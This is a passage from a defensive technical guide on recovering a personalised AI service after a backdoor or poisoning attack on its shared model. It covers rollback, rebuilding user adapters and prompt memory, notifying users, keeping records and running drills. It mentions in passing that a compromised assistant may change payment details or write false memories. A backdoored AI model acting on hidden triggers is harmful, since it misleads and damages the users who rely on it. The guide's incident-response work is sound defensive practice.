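NIST lists pruning, retraining and fine-tuning as ways to repair a model with a backdoor. Given the experiments on persistent backdoors, fine-tuning is a poor substitute for restoring a clean saved copy. Waiting for the backdoor to fade isn't reliable either. NIST reports that most backdoors in federated learning fade if the attackers stop taking part regularly, but that those in little-used parameters last longer.

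Restoring the shared model does not repair the users' versions made from it. What they need depends on the design:

| What personalises the service | What to do after the rollback |
|---|---|
| A full copy of the weights | Discard it and adapt the clean model again |
| An adapter trained for the user | Train it again on the clean model |
| An adapter from a hypernetwork | Generate it again if the hypernetwork, the base model or the profile was bad |
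| Stored examples and a feature extractor | Recompute the stored features with the clean extractor |
| A profile and memory in the prompt | Keep the genuine entries, and remove false ones and any that the compromised model wrote |

An adapter may need retraining even if it contains no backdoor. Suppose the right value of some parameter for a user is 10, and the attack moved the shared value from 8 to 11. The user's adapter learned to subtract 1. When the shared model is restored, the same adapter turns 8 into 7, which is further from the right value than using no adapter. A new adapter would learn to add 2.

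Users can keep their versions if those were adapted before the attack and have received nothing from the shared model since. If the attack reached only one user's examples or memory, the operator can rebuild that user's version without changing the shared model. If the service no longer has a user's original examples, it should offer the user the clean shared model and ask for new examples.

An operator can rebuild generated adapters quickly. At the speed reported earlier, 2 million would take about 13 days on one machine, or about three hours on 100. Training the adapters instead would take the same 100 machines nearly five days. The operator should start with accounts that can make payments or handle medical information, and restore personalisation to a small group before everyone else.

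### Telling users and outside bodies

Users need to know when their version was affected, what it may have done and what they should check. Someone whose assistant may have changed payment details has to act sooner than someone who received biased product recommendations. The notice to users should distinguish confirmed harm from possible exposure and tell them whether they have to supply new examples. It should not include a working trigger while affected versions are still in use.

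The operator should also tell any company that builds on the shared model or uses the same adapter, because rolling back the operator's system does not change their copies. CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency, urges its partners to include sharing information about AI incidents in their response plans. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) recommends a web form that sends reports through an encrypted channel. Such sharing is voluntary, but privacy law or a contract may require a report by a deadline, so the operator should find out which rules apply before an incident.

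### Records to keep before an attack

| Record | What it allows the operator to do |
|---|---|
| Saved shared models, with dates, hashes and test results | Choose a clean version to restore |
| Which accounts contributed to each training round | Find the first hostile contribution and related accounts |
| The shared model, adapters and hypernetwork behind each user's version | List the exposed users |
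| Original examples and profiles, with their sources | Rebuild users' versions without the bad data |
| Memory entries, their sources and any copies made from them | Remove a false memory completely |
| Tool calls and relevant requests | Find users who suffered harm |
| Adaptation settings and software versions | Reproduce a user's version and check the repair |

NIST recommends monitoring and logging so that operators can detect and respond to attempted and successful prompt attacks. A personalised service needs more than ordinary activity logs, which may not show which version of the model produced an answer. If encryption hides individual updates, the operator can still record who took part in each training round, but may be unable to tell which participant sent the hostile update.

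The operator must keep saved models for longer than an attack might stay hidden. If the operator keeps copies for 30 days and finds an attack 60 days after it began, no clean copy is left. Weekly copies kept for a year would cover most of that risk with only 52 files. User records need shorter limits and must follow the deletion rules discussed earlier, so some old versions will be impossible to rebuild.

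The operator can test the records with a drill. One person adds a harmless change to a shared adapter in the test copy. The response team then has to list every simulated account that received it, restore the earlier adapter and rebuild the affected versions. The time the drill takes is a better basis for the response plan than an estimate.
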